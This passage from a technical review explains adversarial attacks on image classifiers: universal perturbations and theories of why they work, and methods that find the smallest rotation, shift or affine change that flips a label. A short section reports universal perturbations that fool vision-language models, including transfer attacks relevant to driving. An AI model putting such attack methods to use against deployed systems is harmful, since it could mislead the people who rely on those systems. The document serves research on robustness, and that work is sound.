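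A universal perturbation computed from only 500 images, or one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of new images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a method that needs no images.

A network has many universal perturbations. Five different shufflings of the sample produced five different vectors for GoogLeNet, and the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1. This variety makes the perturbations hard to remove by training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten vectors for VGG-F and fine-tuned the network for five passes on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. A newly computed vector then fooled it on 76.2 per cent of images, down from 93.7 per cent. After a second round with ten new vectors, the rate was 80.0 per cent.

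### Dominant labels

The new labels are spread very unevenly over the 1,000 classes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in a cluster pointed to the same label. One cluster included great grey owls, nematodes, digital clocks and space shuttles.

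They suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many places. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues support this by reporting that the network also gave dominant labels to random points as far from the origin as typical photographs. The dominant labels also differ between classifiers, so the appearance of the objects alone does not determine them.

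### Normals that point in similar directions

According to the 2017 review, a random vector must be ten times as long as a universal perturbation to fool 90 per cent of images. At an l2 length of 2,000, a universal perturbation fooled about 85 per cent of images on CaffeNet, while a random vector fooled only 10 per cent. This gap implies that the boundary faces in related directions near different images, since otherwise no fixed vector could do much better than a random one.

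Even that 10 per cent probably consists of images that were already very close to the boundary. A random vector of length 2,000 has a component of only about 2,000/√d, or 5, along any given normal to the boundary. Most images are about 50 from the boundary, judging by the figures in the 2016 paper.

To test whether CaffeNet's decision boundary has a similar orientation near different images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each validation image's adversarial perturbation, which gives the boundary's normal near that image. They scaled these vectors to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, whose squares measure how much of the columns' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all n columns were parallel, one singular value would be √n and the rest zero, while if they were all perpendicular, every singular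 value would be 1.

The singular values of the boundary normals fell quickly compared with those of an equal number of random unit vectors. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A small sample of images can reveal much of this subspace, which helps explain why a perturbation computed from 500 images fooled many others.

A random vector of length 2,000, drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, fooled nearly 38 per cent of images not used to compute the subspace. This is almost four times the rate for an unrestricted random vector, so the shared subspace matters. But it is less than half the rate of the algorithm, which searches for a particularly effective direction.

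### The flat model

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) turned these observations into two theorems in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, which appeared at ICLR 2018 as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*. For simplicity, both theorems assume that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, so all lengths below are multiples of that distance.

The first theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat, or at least no further away than a flat one would be. It also assumes that a subspace S of dimension m contains at least a fraction q of the length of almost every normal. Then some vector v of length

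√(em) / (δq), where e ≈ 2.718,

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images when one either adds or subtracts it.

The choice of sign is necessary when one flat boundary separates two classes. A vector that moves images of one class towards the boundary moves images of the other class away from it, so it can fool only about half of all images if the classes are equally common.

The proof draws v at random from S. The component of v along a normal inside S is typically about 1/√m of v's length, so a length of order √m is enough for most images. If random vectors change the label of a 1 − δ share of the images on average, at least one vector must change the label of at least that share.

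For a linear classifier with L classes, every normal is the difference between two weight vectors, so the normals lie in a subspace of dimension m, where m is at most L − 1. With 1,000 classes, √m is at most about 32, while √d is 388 for a colour photograph. For deep networks, the subspace of normals typically has more dimensions than there are classes, and the bound becomes too large to explain the vectors that the algorithm finds.

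### The curved model

A curved boundary can be reached in directions that would miss a flat one. Suppose a plane contains an image, its adversarial perturbation r* and a direction v perpendicular to r*. If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, moving the image along v never reaches it. If the boundary is a circle of radius R that bends around the image, the image crosses it after a distance of √(2R − 1), with lengths measured in units of the length of r*. For R = 50, this is about 10. Moving along −v crosses the boundary at the same distance.

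If many images share the direction v, and the boundary curves around each of them in this way, one vector can fool them all. The second theorem makes this precise. Suppose that there is a subspace S of dimension m with the following property. For almost every image and at least a share 1 − β of the directions v in S, the image's own region, cut by the plane of r* and v, lies inside a disk of radius R that touches the boundary at the end of r*. This has to hold only as far out as the perturbation reaches. Then some vector of length at most

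√(2R) + 2R √(2 ln(2/δ) / m)

changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, without any choice of sign.

(The paper uses κ = 1/(2R) and describes the disk's radius as 1/κ. Its equation for the boundary omits the factor ½ in the second-order approximation, which accounts for the difference.)

The first term is roughly the distance to the circle in a direction perpendicular to r*. The second allows for vectors that point slightly away from the nearest boundary point. This term shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in a larger subspace is closer to perpendicular to any given normal. With R = 50, m = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 + 27 = 37. The flat theorem gives 330 for the same m and δ, even if the subspace contains every normal. A smaller R, which means a sharper bend, lowers the bound further.

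The theorem requires positive curvature only in a small subspace, provided that many images share it. It is therefore consistent with the measurements of boundary shape, in which most principal curvatures were near zero and the rest tended to be negative.

### Testing the curved model

To find such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature near 100 training images for LeNet on CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature matrices and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. Near 1,000 new images, the boundary was also positively curved on average in these directions, most strongly when they kept only a few.

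They then drew random vectors from this subspace, each a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. These vectors fooled nearly 85 per cent of new images, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn from the subspace of normals reached at most 65 per cent, according to Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis, so curvature adds something that the normals alone do not provide.

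The thesis also reports a test on ImageNet with CaffeNet. The most curved shared direction, computed from only 200 images, fooled 67.2 per cent of new images at a length of 2,000. The subspace of normals fooled 38 per cent, but the comparison is uneven because that figure comes from a random vector in 100 dimensions rather than the best direction. The algorithm did better than both, at about 85 per cent. Moosavi Dezfooli suspects that the small number of images partly explains why the curved direction fooled fewer images than the algorithm.

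Cross-sections of the boundary support the same conclusion. The boundary bent sharply around the image in planes that contained a universal perturbation from the 2016 algorithm, even though that algorithm does not explicitly use curvature. In random planes, the boundary was nearly straight. The thesis shows the same contrast for two residual networks.

Different networks also share some of the curved directions. The subspaces for LeNet and Network in Network had several directions almost in common, and VGG-16's decision boundary was positively curved along a direction computed for CaffeNet in most of the cross-sections shown. This would explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks. An attacker also has a whole subspace to choose from, which would explain why so many perturbations still work after a network is fine-tuned on ten of them.

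### Perturbations as features

Dominant labels suggest another explanation, that the network classifies the perturbation itself as a picture of something. To test this, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, fed VGG-19 the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two. They then measured how strongly the full list of class scores for the sum correlated with the list for each part.

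They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the classifier gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96 per cent of these cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a universal perturbation designed to make the network classify images as sea lions. The network's scores for the perturbed image correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with its scores for the original photograph. The perturbation still dominated, but less clearly, when it was universal but had no target class. When the perturbation was computed for a single image, the photograph dominated. They concluded that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that images act as noise added to them.

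If so, an attacker shouldn't need the original training images, because any photographs could supply the noise. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by computing targeted universal perturbations from unrelated images. These perturbations worked about as well as ones computed from the training data.

This explanation also works with flat boundaries. Consider a linear classifier with many classes, whose weight vectors have equal lengths but different directions. Adding a positive multiple of one class's weight vector to an image raises that class's score more than any other, so a large enough multiple gives every image that label. The limit of about one half for flat boundaries applies with two classes but not with a thousand. The feature explanation does not account for why such a faint pattern can outweigh a whole photograph.

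The two explanations may also describe the same directions. Jetley and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, argued that universal perturbations act like features of a class through highly curved directions. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also reports their finding that networks rely on these same directions for their accuracy.

### How much the features predict

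*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) examined what the features look like and how useful they are, using targeted perturbations computed for a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet classes. When magnified, the universal ones contained recognisable bird heads, dog faces and car outlines. The patches that most clearly resembled the target class also had the greatest effect on the network when tested alone.

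Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them across the image. Perturbations computed for single images dropped to 10 per cent success, the level of chance, after a shift of more than eight pixels.

Despite their recognisable patterns, universal perturbations were less useful for learning the true classes than perturbations computed for single images. Park and colleagues found this by repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, training new networks on images whose only link to their labels was an added perturbation. The new network labelled 74.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly when trained with single-image perturbations, but 23.2 per cent when trained with universal ones.

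Accuracy fell as each perturbation had to work on more images at once, from 57.4 per cent for 8 images to 34.3 per cent for 16 and 21.8 per cent for 32. Universal perturbations therefore contain features of the target class, but only a small part of the predictive information in ordinary adversarial perturbations.

Universal perturbations also transferred less well than perturbations computed for each image. Park and colleagues compared perturbed images that had fooled the original network, and those with universal perturbations were less likely to make a second ResNet-18 or a VGG-16 choose the target class. The transfer rates reported in 2016 are high for the same vector added to every image, but an adversary who can compute a separate perturbation for each image may do better.

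### Vision-language models

Recent work shows that universal perturbations also fool models that process images and text together. *LAMP* (2026) uses pre-trained models to learn universal perturbations for tasks in which a model must compare several images, such as deciding which of two places is more developed. The attack succeeded in 70.23 per cent of cases against one published defence and 69.21 per cent against another. A 2025 method reached 56.33 per cent against the first. These rates are for answers to questions, so they are not directly comparable with the fooling rates of 2016. They also do not show whether shared curved directions cause the errors.

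*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attacks both image and text inputs, combining one fixed image perturbation with one fixed replacement word. The attack learns both on a substitute model, without access to the target model, its data or its task, so it relies entirely on their transfer to the target.

Transfer matters most when an attacker cannot know which model is in use, for example when they place a patch beside a road to mislead passing cars. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) noted that no earlier work had tested universal attacks on vision-language models for driving.

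## Manitest and ManiFool: the smallest transformation that changes the label

All the perturbations so far add numbers to pixel values. Moving, tilting or zooming a camera instead rearranges the picture's content. Researchers call a classifier invariant if its label stays the same under such changes. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured invariance by the smallest transformation that changes the label. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, credit them with first observing that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

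The allowed perturbations now form a group of transformations, which means that undoing one, or applying two in a row, gives another member of the group. (Rotations of at most 90 degrees are not a group, because two in a row can exceed the limit.) Shifts have two parameters. The similarity group adds rotation and scaling, for a total of four. The affine group adds stretching and slanting, for a total of six, and the projective group adds perspective, for a total of eight.

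### Degrees, pixels and distance

Finding the smallest transformation requires a way to measure the size of each one. Comparing parameters does not work, because different kinds of transformation may have no common unit. Kanbak's master's thesis, *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (2017), gives the example of a 50-pixel shift and a 90-degree rotation. The effect of a transformation also depends on the picture, since a rotation leaves a centred disc unchanged but can turn a landscape on its side.

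The l2 norm of the difference between the two images solves both problems, but once an object no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further barely changes the norm. Fawzi and Frossard compare a bar that has shifted slightly with one that has shifted and rotated a long way. Neither overlaps the original bar, so both have the same l2 distance from it, yet a classifier that recognises the second bar is more robust than one that recognises only the first.

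Manitest and ManiFool treat all the transformed versions of an image as a curved surface in image space, called the transformation manifold, which has as many dimensions as the transformation group has parameters. The geodesic distance between two images is the length of the shortest path between them on this surface. One can approximate the length of a path by dividing the path into many small transformations and adding the pixel distances between successive images.

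A round blob shows the difference between geodesic distance and pixel distance. Its brightness at distance s from its centre is exp(−s²/(2σ²)), with a width σ of 2 pixels, on an unbounded black background. Shifting the blob changes the image at a constant rate of 1/(σ√2), or 0.354, times its norm per pixel, so a shift of t pixels has a normalised geodesic distance of t/(σ√2). The normalised pixel distance is √(2 − 2exp(−t²/(4σ²))), which never exceeds √2.

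| Shift | Normalised pixel distance | Normalised geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 8 pixels | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| 16 pixels | 1.41 | 5.66 |

The pixel distance is nearly the same for shifts of 8 and 16 pixels, while the geodesic distance doubles. The geodesic distance also depends on the detail in the image, so halving a blob's width doubles the distance for the same shift.

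### The length of a path and the invariance score

Let γ(t) be a path through the parameters of the group, from the untransformed image at t = 0 to the transformed one at t = 1. Its length is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖d/dt I_γ(t)‖₂ dt = ∫₀¹ √(γ′(t)ᵀ G γ′(t)) dt,

where I_γ(t) is the image at point t of the path. The matrix G converts changes of parameters into changes of the image. For rotation alone it is a single number,

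G = ‖∂I_θ/∂θ‖₂²,

the squared rate at which the image changes with the angle θ. For rotation and scale together, G is a two-by-two matrix. The squared rates for the two parameters stand on its diagonal, and the other entries are the inner product of the two rates of change, which is zero if rotation and scaling change the image in perpendicular directions.

G gives degrees and pixels a common unit. Suppose the blob sits 10 pixels from the centre of the image. Rotating the image by one degree moves the blob 0.17 pixels along an arc, which adds about 0.06 to the normalised length. A 90-degree rotation moves it 15.7 pixels, for a length of 5.55. If the group also contains shifts, the blob can move to its new position in a straight line of 14.1 pixels, which reduces the distance to 5.0. The same change to the image can therefore have a smaller geodesic distance in a larger group.

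Fawzi and Frossard define the invariance score of a classifier f at an image I as

Δ(I; f) = min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖₂ over all τ in the group, subject to f(I_τ) ≠ f(I).

Here e is the transformation that changes nothing, I_τ is the transformed image, and d is the geodesic distance. The score is the pointwise robustness in this metric, scaled by the norm of the image. The average score over images is the global robustness.

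A path along a curved surface is never shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the score is at least the length of the adversarial perturbation divided by the norm of the image. In practice the score is much higher. In Kanbak's thesis, DeepFool's perturbations of ImageNet photographs for ResNet-18 averaged 0.16 per cent of the image's norm. Invariance scores for the same network are typically of order 1.

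### Manitest

Manitest finds the score by spreading outwards from the original image, like a ripple, until it meets another label:

1. Lay a grid over the parameters. Fawzi and Frossard used steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. Give the original image distance 0 and every other grid point an infinite distance.
2. Of the grid points whose distance is not yet final, take the one with the smallest distance and make that distance final.
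3. Transform the image accordingly and classify it. If the label has changed, stop and divide the distance by the norm of the image.
4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring grid points and return to step 2.

Manitest visits the grid points in order of increasing distance, so the first one with a new label is the nearest such point on the grid. It needs only labels, not gradients, so it works for any classifier.

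Manitest uses fast marching, which resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm but lets the path enter a grid point from anywhere on the line between two of its neighbours. Dijkstra's paths must follow the grid lines, so the distance between diagonally opposite corners of a unit square comes out as 2 instead of 1.41. Refining the grid does not reduce this error, because a staircase with smaller steps is just as long. Fast marching gives 1.71, and its error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

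This convergence is guaranteed only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the image changes equally fast in every parameter direction. Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that real images violate this condition, but they found the distances accurate in practice when the steps were small enough.

Running time is a greater limitation. It grows only as N log N, where N is the number of grid points visited, but N grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A search that covers ten values of each parameter visits 100 points for shifts, 10,000 for similarity transformations and a million for affine ones.

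### What Manitest found

Fawzi and Frossard first compared four classifiers of handwritten digits. Two were support vector machines, one linear and one with a Gaussian kernel. The third was a convolutional network with two hidden layers, and the fourth used a scattering transform, a fixed series of filters whose output is designed to change little when the image deforms.

| | Linear | Gaussian kernel | Convolutional network | Scattering transform |
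|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, rotation and scale | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, similarity | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

For the blob, a score of 1.7 would correspond to a shift of 4.8 pixels. The network and the scattering transform have almost the same error, but the scattering transform tolerates clearly larger shifts, so accuracy alone does not measure invariance. Every classifier necessarily scores lowest on the similarity group, because that group contains the other two.

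Scores vary widely between images, which the averages do not show. For one handwritten 4, Fawzi and Frossard report scores under rotation and scaling of 0.05 for the linear classifier, 1.2 for the Gaussian kernel, 1.6 for the network and 2.2 for the scattering transform. A slight change of scale changed the linear classifier's label. The network and the scattering transform recognised this digit across a wide range of sizes, but only under moderate rotations.

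Fawzi and Frossard also trained both support vector machines on transformed copies of the digits (data augmentation), using random shifts of up to 3 pixels, scales between 0.7 and 1.3, and rotations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Both machines' scores rose as more copies were added. The Gaussian kernel's similarity score rose by about half, which put it above the network and level with the scattering transform. The comparison favors the kernel, because the network was not trained on transformed copies, but the result shows that a classifier with no built-in invariance can learn a good deal of it from data.

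Manitest tested convolutional networks with one, two and three layers on CIFAR-10. The invariance scores rose with each layer for all three groups of transformations. The third layer raised the scores strongly, although it reduced the test error only from 25.0 to 22.7 per cent. Each layer also contained a pooling step, which summarises small neighbourhoods of the image and so discards exact positions. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of depth from that of additional pooling.

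The scores on CIFAR-10 were generally much smaller than on digits. Fawzi and Frossard suggest that invariance is harder to achieve there, and the pictures support this, since images with an average score or less look almost the same after the transformation. But part of the gap may come from the normalisation. For example, adding a uniform grey background at a quarter of the blob's height, in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, raises the norm of the image but does not change when the blob moves. Ignoring borders, the score of the same 4-pixel shift falls from 1.41 to 0.53. The scores are therefore most reliable for comparing classifiers on the same images.

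### ManiFool

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the exhaustive ripple with a single path that heads for the decision boundary. Their algorithm, ManiFool, is a relative of DeepFool that stays on the transformation manifold. For a given rival class, let g be the score of the original label minus the score of the rival. ManiFool then proceeds as follows:

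1. Calculate the matrix J, which has one column per parameter. Each column lists how fast every pixel changes with that parameter. Together the columns span the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the manifold at the current image.
2. Project the downhill direction of g onto the tangent space: u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇g.
3. Choose the step length that lowers g most, and add a fraction of the previous step as momentum.
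4. Convert the step into a transformation, and apply it.
5. If the label has not changed, return to step 1.

The matrix JᵀJ in the second step is the metric matrix G, so ManiFool looks for the largest fall in g per unit of change in the image, rather than per degree or per pixel. Suppose that shifting the image by one pixel changes it by a length of 4 and lowers g by 8, while rotating it by one degree changes it by a length of 1 and lowers g by 3. If the two changes are perpendicular, the formula gives u = (8/16, 3/1), a shift of half a pixel for every three degrees of rotation. Although a one-pixel shift lowers g more than a one-degree rotation does, rotation lowers g more for the same change in the image.

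A step in the tangent space leaves the manifold, because the manifold is curved. ManiFool brings it back with the matrix exponential. Each parameter has a generator, a matrix Aⱼ that describes an infinitely small transformation of that kind, and the step u becomes the transformation

exp(X) = 1 + X + X²/2 + X³/6 + …, where X = u₁A₁ + u₂A₂ + …

and 1 stands for the identity matrix. For a rotation by half a radian, the first two terms alone would also enlarge the image by 12 per cent. The remaining terms cancel the enlargement and leave a pure rotation.

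For a classifier with many classes, ManiFool makes a separate run towards each candidate class and keeps the result with the smallest geodesic distance. A run stops as soon as the label changes, even if the new label isn't the target class. To save time, Kanbak and colleagues tried only the classes with the highest scores at the original image. The version in the thesis instead chose the nearest class again at each step, which sometimes made it oscillate between two classes without making progress.

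ManiFool also needs a quick way to measure geodesic distance. Kanbak and colleagues assume that the shortest path applies the final transformation gradually and evenly, and they add up the pixel distances along it. They checked this estimate against fast marching, using three random shifts of each of 200 digits. The two measures had a correlation of 0.9988, and their estimate was lower by 0.11 on average, with a mean distance of 2.52.

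Shifts are the easiest case, however. Away from the borders, shifting an image changes it at the same rate wherever it is, so the direct path is the shortest. When rotations and shifts are combined, another path may be shorter. In the example of the off-centre blob, the direct path for a 90-degree rotation follows the arc and has a length of 5.55, 11 per cent more than the true distance of 5.0.

### ManiFool against Manitest

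Kanbak and colleagues ran both methods on 1,000 digits, using a small convolutional network and the direct estimate of distance in each case. The times are averages per image.

| Group | Parameters | ManiFool | Manitest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 (2.6 s) | 1.54 (2.7 s) |
| Rotation and shifts | 3 | 1.40 (3.6 s) | 1.33 (23.9 s) |
| Scale and shifts | 3 | 1.41 (6.2 s) | 1.32 (34.6 s) |
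| Similarity | 4 | 1.26 (3.1 s) | 1.25 (29.5 s) |

ManiFool's transformations were on average between 1 and 9 per cent larger than Manitest's. ManiFool was no faster for shifts but almost ten times as fast for the similarity group. In the thesis, Kanbak did not run Manitest on affine or projective transformations because it would have taken too long.

Manitest can also overestimate the smallest transformation, because its grid can miss a small region with a different label. For some digits, Kanbak found that ManiFool, which isn't limited to grid points, returned a smaller transformation than Manitest. Apart from small errors in measuring distance, both methods give upper bounds on the true score.

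### Seven networks on ImageNet

Because the method needed less computation, Kanbak and colleagues could test large networks, which they believed nobody had done quantitatively before. They tested AlexNet, three residual networks (ResNet-18, -34 and -50) and three VGG networks (VGG-11, -13 and -16) on 5,000 validation photographs. A small affine transformation, which they describe as imperceptible, made AlexNet label a sorrel horse as a basset, a kind of dog.

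Within each family, deeper networks had higher invariance scores for both similarity and affine transformations. Across families, neither depth nor size determined the ranking. ResNet-18 has more layers than VGG-16 but scored lower, and VGG-16 has more weights than ResNet-50 but scored lower. Deeper networks in a family are also usually more accurate. The three residual networks in the thesis had error rates of 30.2, 26.7 and 23.9 per cent, from shallowest to deepest, so the rise in invariance might be related to better training overall rather than to depth itself.

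As with digits, larger transformation groups gave lower scores. The supplementary material for *Geometric robustness of deep networks* shows ten ResNet-18 examples for each group, with different photographs for each group. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 7.47 for similarity transformations, from 0.06 to 6.24 for affine ones and from 0.03 to 1.91 for projective ones. An average therefore combines photographs that are practically on the decision boundary with others whose label changes only after a large transformation.

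### Random transformations at a fixed distance

The invariance score describes the worst case, but a camera rarely moves in the worst possible way, so Kanbak and colleagues added a second measure. It is the smallest geodesic distance r at which random transformations of that size change the label at least half the time, pooled over all images.

To sample a transformation at distance r, the procedure draws a random direction in the tangent space and moves along it in small steps, adding up the pixel distances. Once the total passes r, a binary search finds the point where it equals r. In some directions the total never reaches r. For example, a pure rotation stops at 180 degrees, and an image can only be enlarged until it shows a single colour. The procedure discards such directions and draws again, so at large distances the sample leaves out transformations that change the image only a little.

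They applied ten random transformations to each of 5,000 photographs at each distance up to 10. Deeper networks again did better within each family, and the two measures were correlated, but the order of the networks differed. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both beat the VGG networks on random transformations, but did not do so consistently in the worst case. A network's rank for everyday camera movements can therefore differ from its rank against an adversary.

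On ImageNet, random noise must be several hundred times as strong as an adversarial perturbation to change the label. The gap should be much smaller for transformations, because a random direction is more likely to lie close to the shortest path to the boundary when the group has only four or six parameters. The averages that Kanbak and colleagues plot are consistent with this, at below 4 for the smallest transformations and up to 10 for random ones.

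### Training on the transformations found

Kanbak and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that ManiFool had transformed just far enough to change the label. One pass through these images raised the affine invariance score from 1.13 to 1.78. Random transformations of a typical ManiFool size raised it to 1.55, and another pass through the original images left it almost unchanged at 1.10. Test accuracy fell by 0.6 per cent.

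As with the gains from training on DeepFool's perturbations, part of this rise could be due to the search getting worse. The test with random transformations avoids this problem because it involves no search. In that test, the rate of changed labels fell by more than 20 per cent at a geodesic distance of 2.5, so at least some of the gain is real.

Engstrom and colleagues considered this fine-tuning less effective than their simpler method, which draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the worst of them. They also find geodesic distance harder to interpret than limits on angle and shift, a fair complaint for anyone who has to specify how far a camera may tilt. But such limits do not establish how many degrees of rotation are equivalent to a one-pixel shift, and they ignore how much a given rotation changes a given image.

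Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, adapted ManiFool for medical images, where training data are scarce. They transformed images until a separate network changed its label, stepped back until the original label returned, and trained on equal numbers of the resulting images and the originals. On photographs of skin lesions, three networks trained this way were more accurate than networks trained with ordinary augmentation, by about 2 to 3 percentage points on unaltered images, 6 to 9 points under random affine transformations, and 10 to 14 points under projective ones.

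The ordinary augmentation used only rotations and flips, while ManiFool used the whole affine group, so the gain under affine transformations may come as much from the wider range of transformations as from ManiFool's search. On unaltered mammograms, ManiFool's advantage over ordinary augmentation was smaller, between zero and 1.7 points.

### Borders, interpolation and local minima

Shifting or rotating an image leaves part of the frame empty, and both Manitest and ManiFool fill that part with black. This is harmless for digits, which already have a black background, but it gives a photograph a black strip or corner that the classifier may never have seen in training. The label might then change because of the black area rather than the object's new position.

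The strip also adds to the distance. In the blob-on-grey example, it raises the score of a 4-pixel shift from 0.53 to 0.80. For the ImageNet tests in his thesis, Kanbak reduced the problem by scaling each photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side, transforming it, and then cutting out the central 224 by 224 pixels. This way, real content can fill the gap for shifts of up to 16 pixels.

Interpolation causes a subtler error. The pixels of a rotated image rarely fall on pixels of the original, so the program averages the nearest ones, which blurs the picture. A shift of half a pixel turns a pattern of alternating black and white columns into uniform grey. A classifier that relies on fine texture may then change its label because the texture has gone, although a camera that moved by the same amount would have recorded it. The blur would accumulate if ManiFool transformed an already transformed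 image at each step, so Kanbak combines all the steps into one transformation and applies it to the original image, which blurs it only once.

Local minima are the most serious problem for ManiFool. It always moves to reduce the score gap, so it can get stuck at a point where every small transformation widens the gap, even though a larger one would change the label. The version in the thesis found a label-changing shift for only 60.7 per cent of digits. The rate was 96 per cent for similarity transformations and over 99 per cent for affine and projective ones, because additional parameters provide more ways to escape a local minimum.

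A second algorithm in the thesis showed that the missing shifts existed. It alternates between computing an adversarial perturbation and finding the transformed image closest to the perturbed one. It found label-changing shifts for 99.9 per cent of digits, though they were longer on average.

The published version of ManiFool added momentum, which Kanbak and colleagues say makes it less likely to get stuck. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network's loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary, and they still questioned how close any gradient-based method can come to an exhaustive search. The comparison with Manitest partly addresses this doubt, because ManiFool's averages were within 9 per cent of a grid search, but it used only one small network and handwritten digits. Nobody made the same check on ImageNet, where the search could get stuck more often on some networks than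 on others and make those networks appear more invariant than they are.

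## Rotations and shifts: exhaustive search and guarantees

Rotations and shifts have only three parameters, so a computer can try every combination on a grid instead of following gradients. Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to roughly 10 per cent of their width (3 pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 24 pixels for ImageNet). Their grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, giving 775 transformations. They counted an image as correctly labelled only if the network got all 775 versions right. Unlike Manitest and ManiFool, this test covers a fixed range and does not measure the distance to the nearest failure.

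### Grid search against gradients

Engstrom and colleagues compared the grid with a single random transformation from the same range, the worst of ten random ones, and a gradient search that took 200 steps from a random start. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Images | Unaltered | One random | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
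| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, a gradient search of 200 steps caused about as many new errors as one random draw. Across the three datasets, the gradient search caused 27 to 33 per cent as many new errors as the grid search.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the many separate peaks in the loss. Many are low, but a gradient search still stops at them. For digits, the loss had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that cause errors also need not be next to each other, so a network might mislabel a photograph at 8 and 20 degrees but not at 14. Searches over pixel values are rarely hampered by low peaks, because the peaks they reach tend to be about equally high.

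A distance estimated with gradients, such as one from ManiFool, can be much too large. Suppose a network misclassifies an image when it is rotated 8 degrees to the left or 25 degrees to the right, but the score gap at first shrinks only when the image is rotated to the right. A search that always reduces the gap will return 25 degrees instead of 8.

Few failures seem to lie between grid points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly.

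### Training, borders and pixel robustness

Random rotations and shifts during training raised accuracy on the grid to 95.8 per cent for digits and 58.9 per cent for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they raised it only to 32.9 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations took about six times as long as ordinary training, but raised the ImageNet figure to 52.8 per cent with no loss on unaltered photographs. When the network also took a majority vote over several random transformations of each test image, the best results were 98.5 per cent for digits, 81.5 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 56.5 per cent for ImageNet.

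Lost content at the edges does not explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks on images with a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame, and grid accuracy was still only 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on ImageNet. But the border does affect what a network learns. A CIFAR-10 network trained on transformed images with black borders scored 59.9 per cent on a grid with black borders and 40.6 per cent when mirrored content filled the gaps.

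Robustness to pixel changes did not carry over to rotations and shifts. Adversarial training against l-infinity perturbations reduced grid accuracy on digits from 26.0 to 1.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it raised grid accuracy slightly, from 2.8 to 6.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy under random transformations. Shifting a digit by a few pixels turns some white pixels black, a far larger change per pixel than this training covers. Combining pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the losses each caused alone.

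### Why convolution does not give shift invariance

Shifting an image can change a convolutional network's output because most networks subsample, for example by keeping only every second value to reduce computation. Without subsampling, a shift of the image should only shift each filter's output, since the network applies the same small filter at every position. Averaging that output over all positions should then give the same result as before the shift.

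In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) give an example in which one bright pixel in a row of seven moves by one position. This report adds the case of no blurring.

| Step | Bright pixel in position 4 | Bright pixel in position 3 | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second value | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
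| Blur the original row | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second blurred value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
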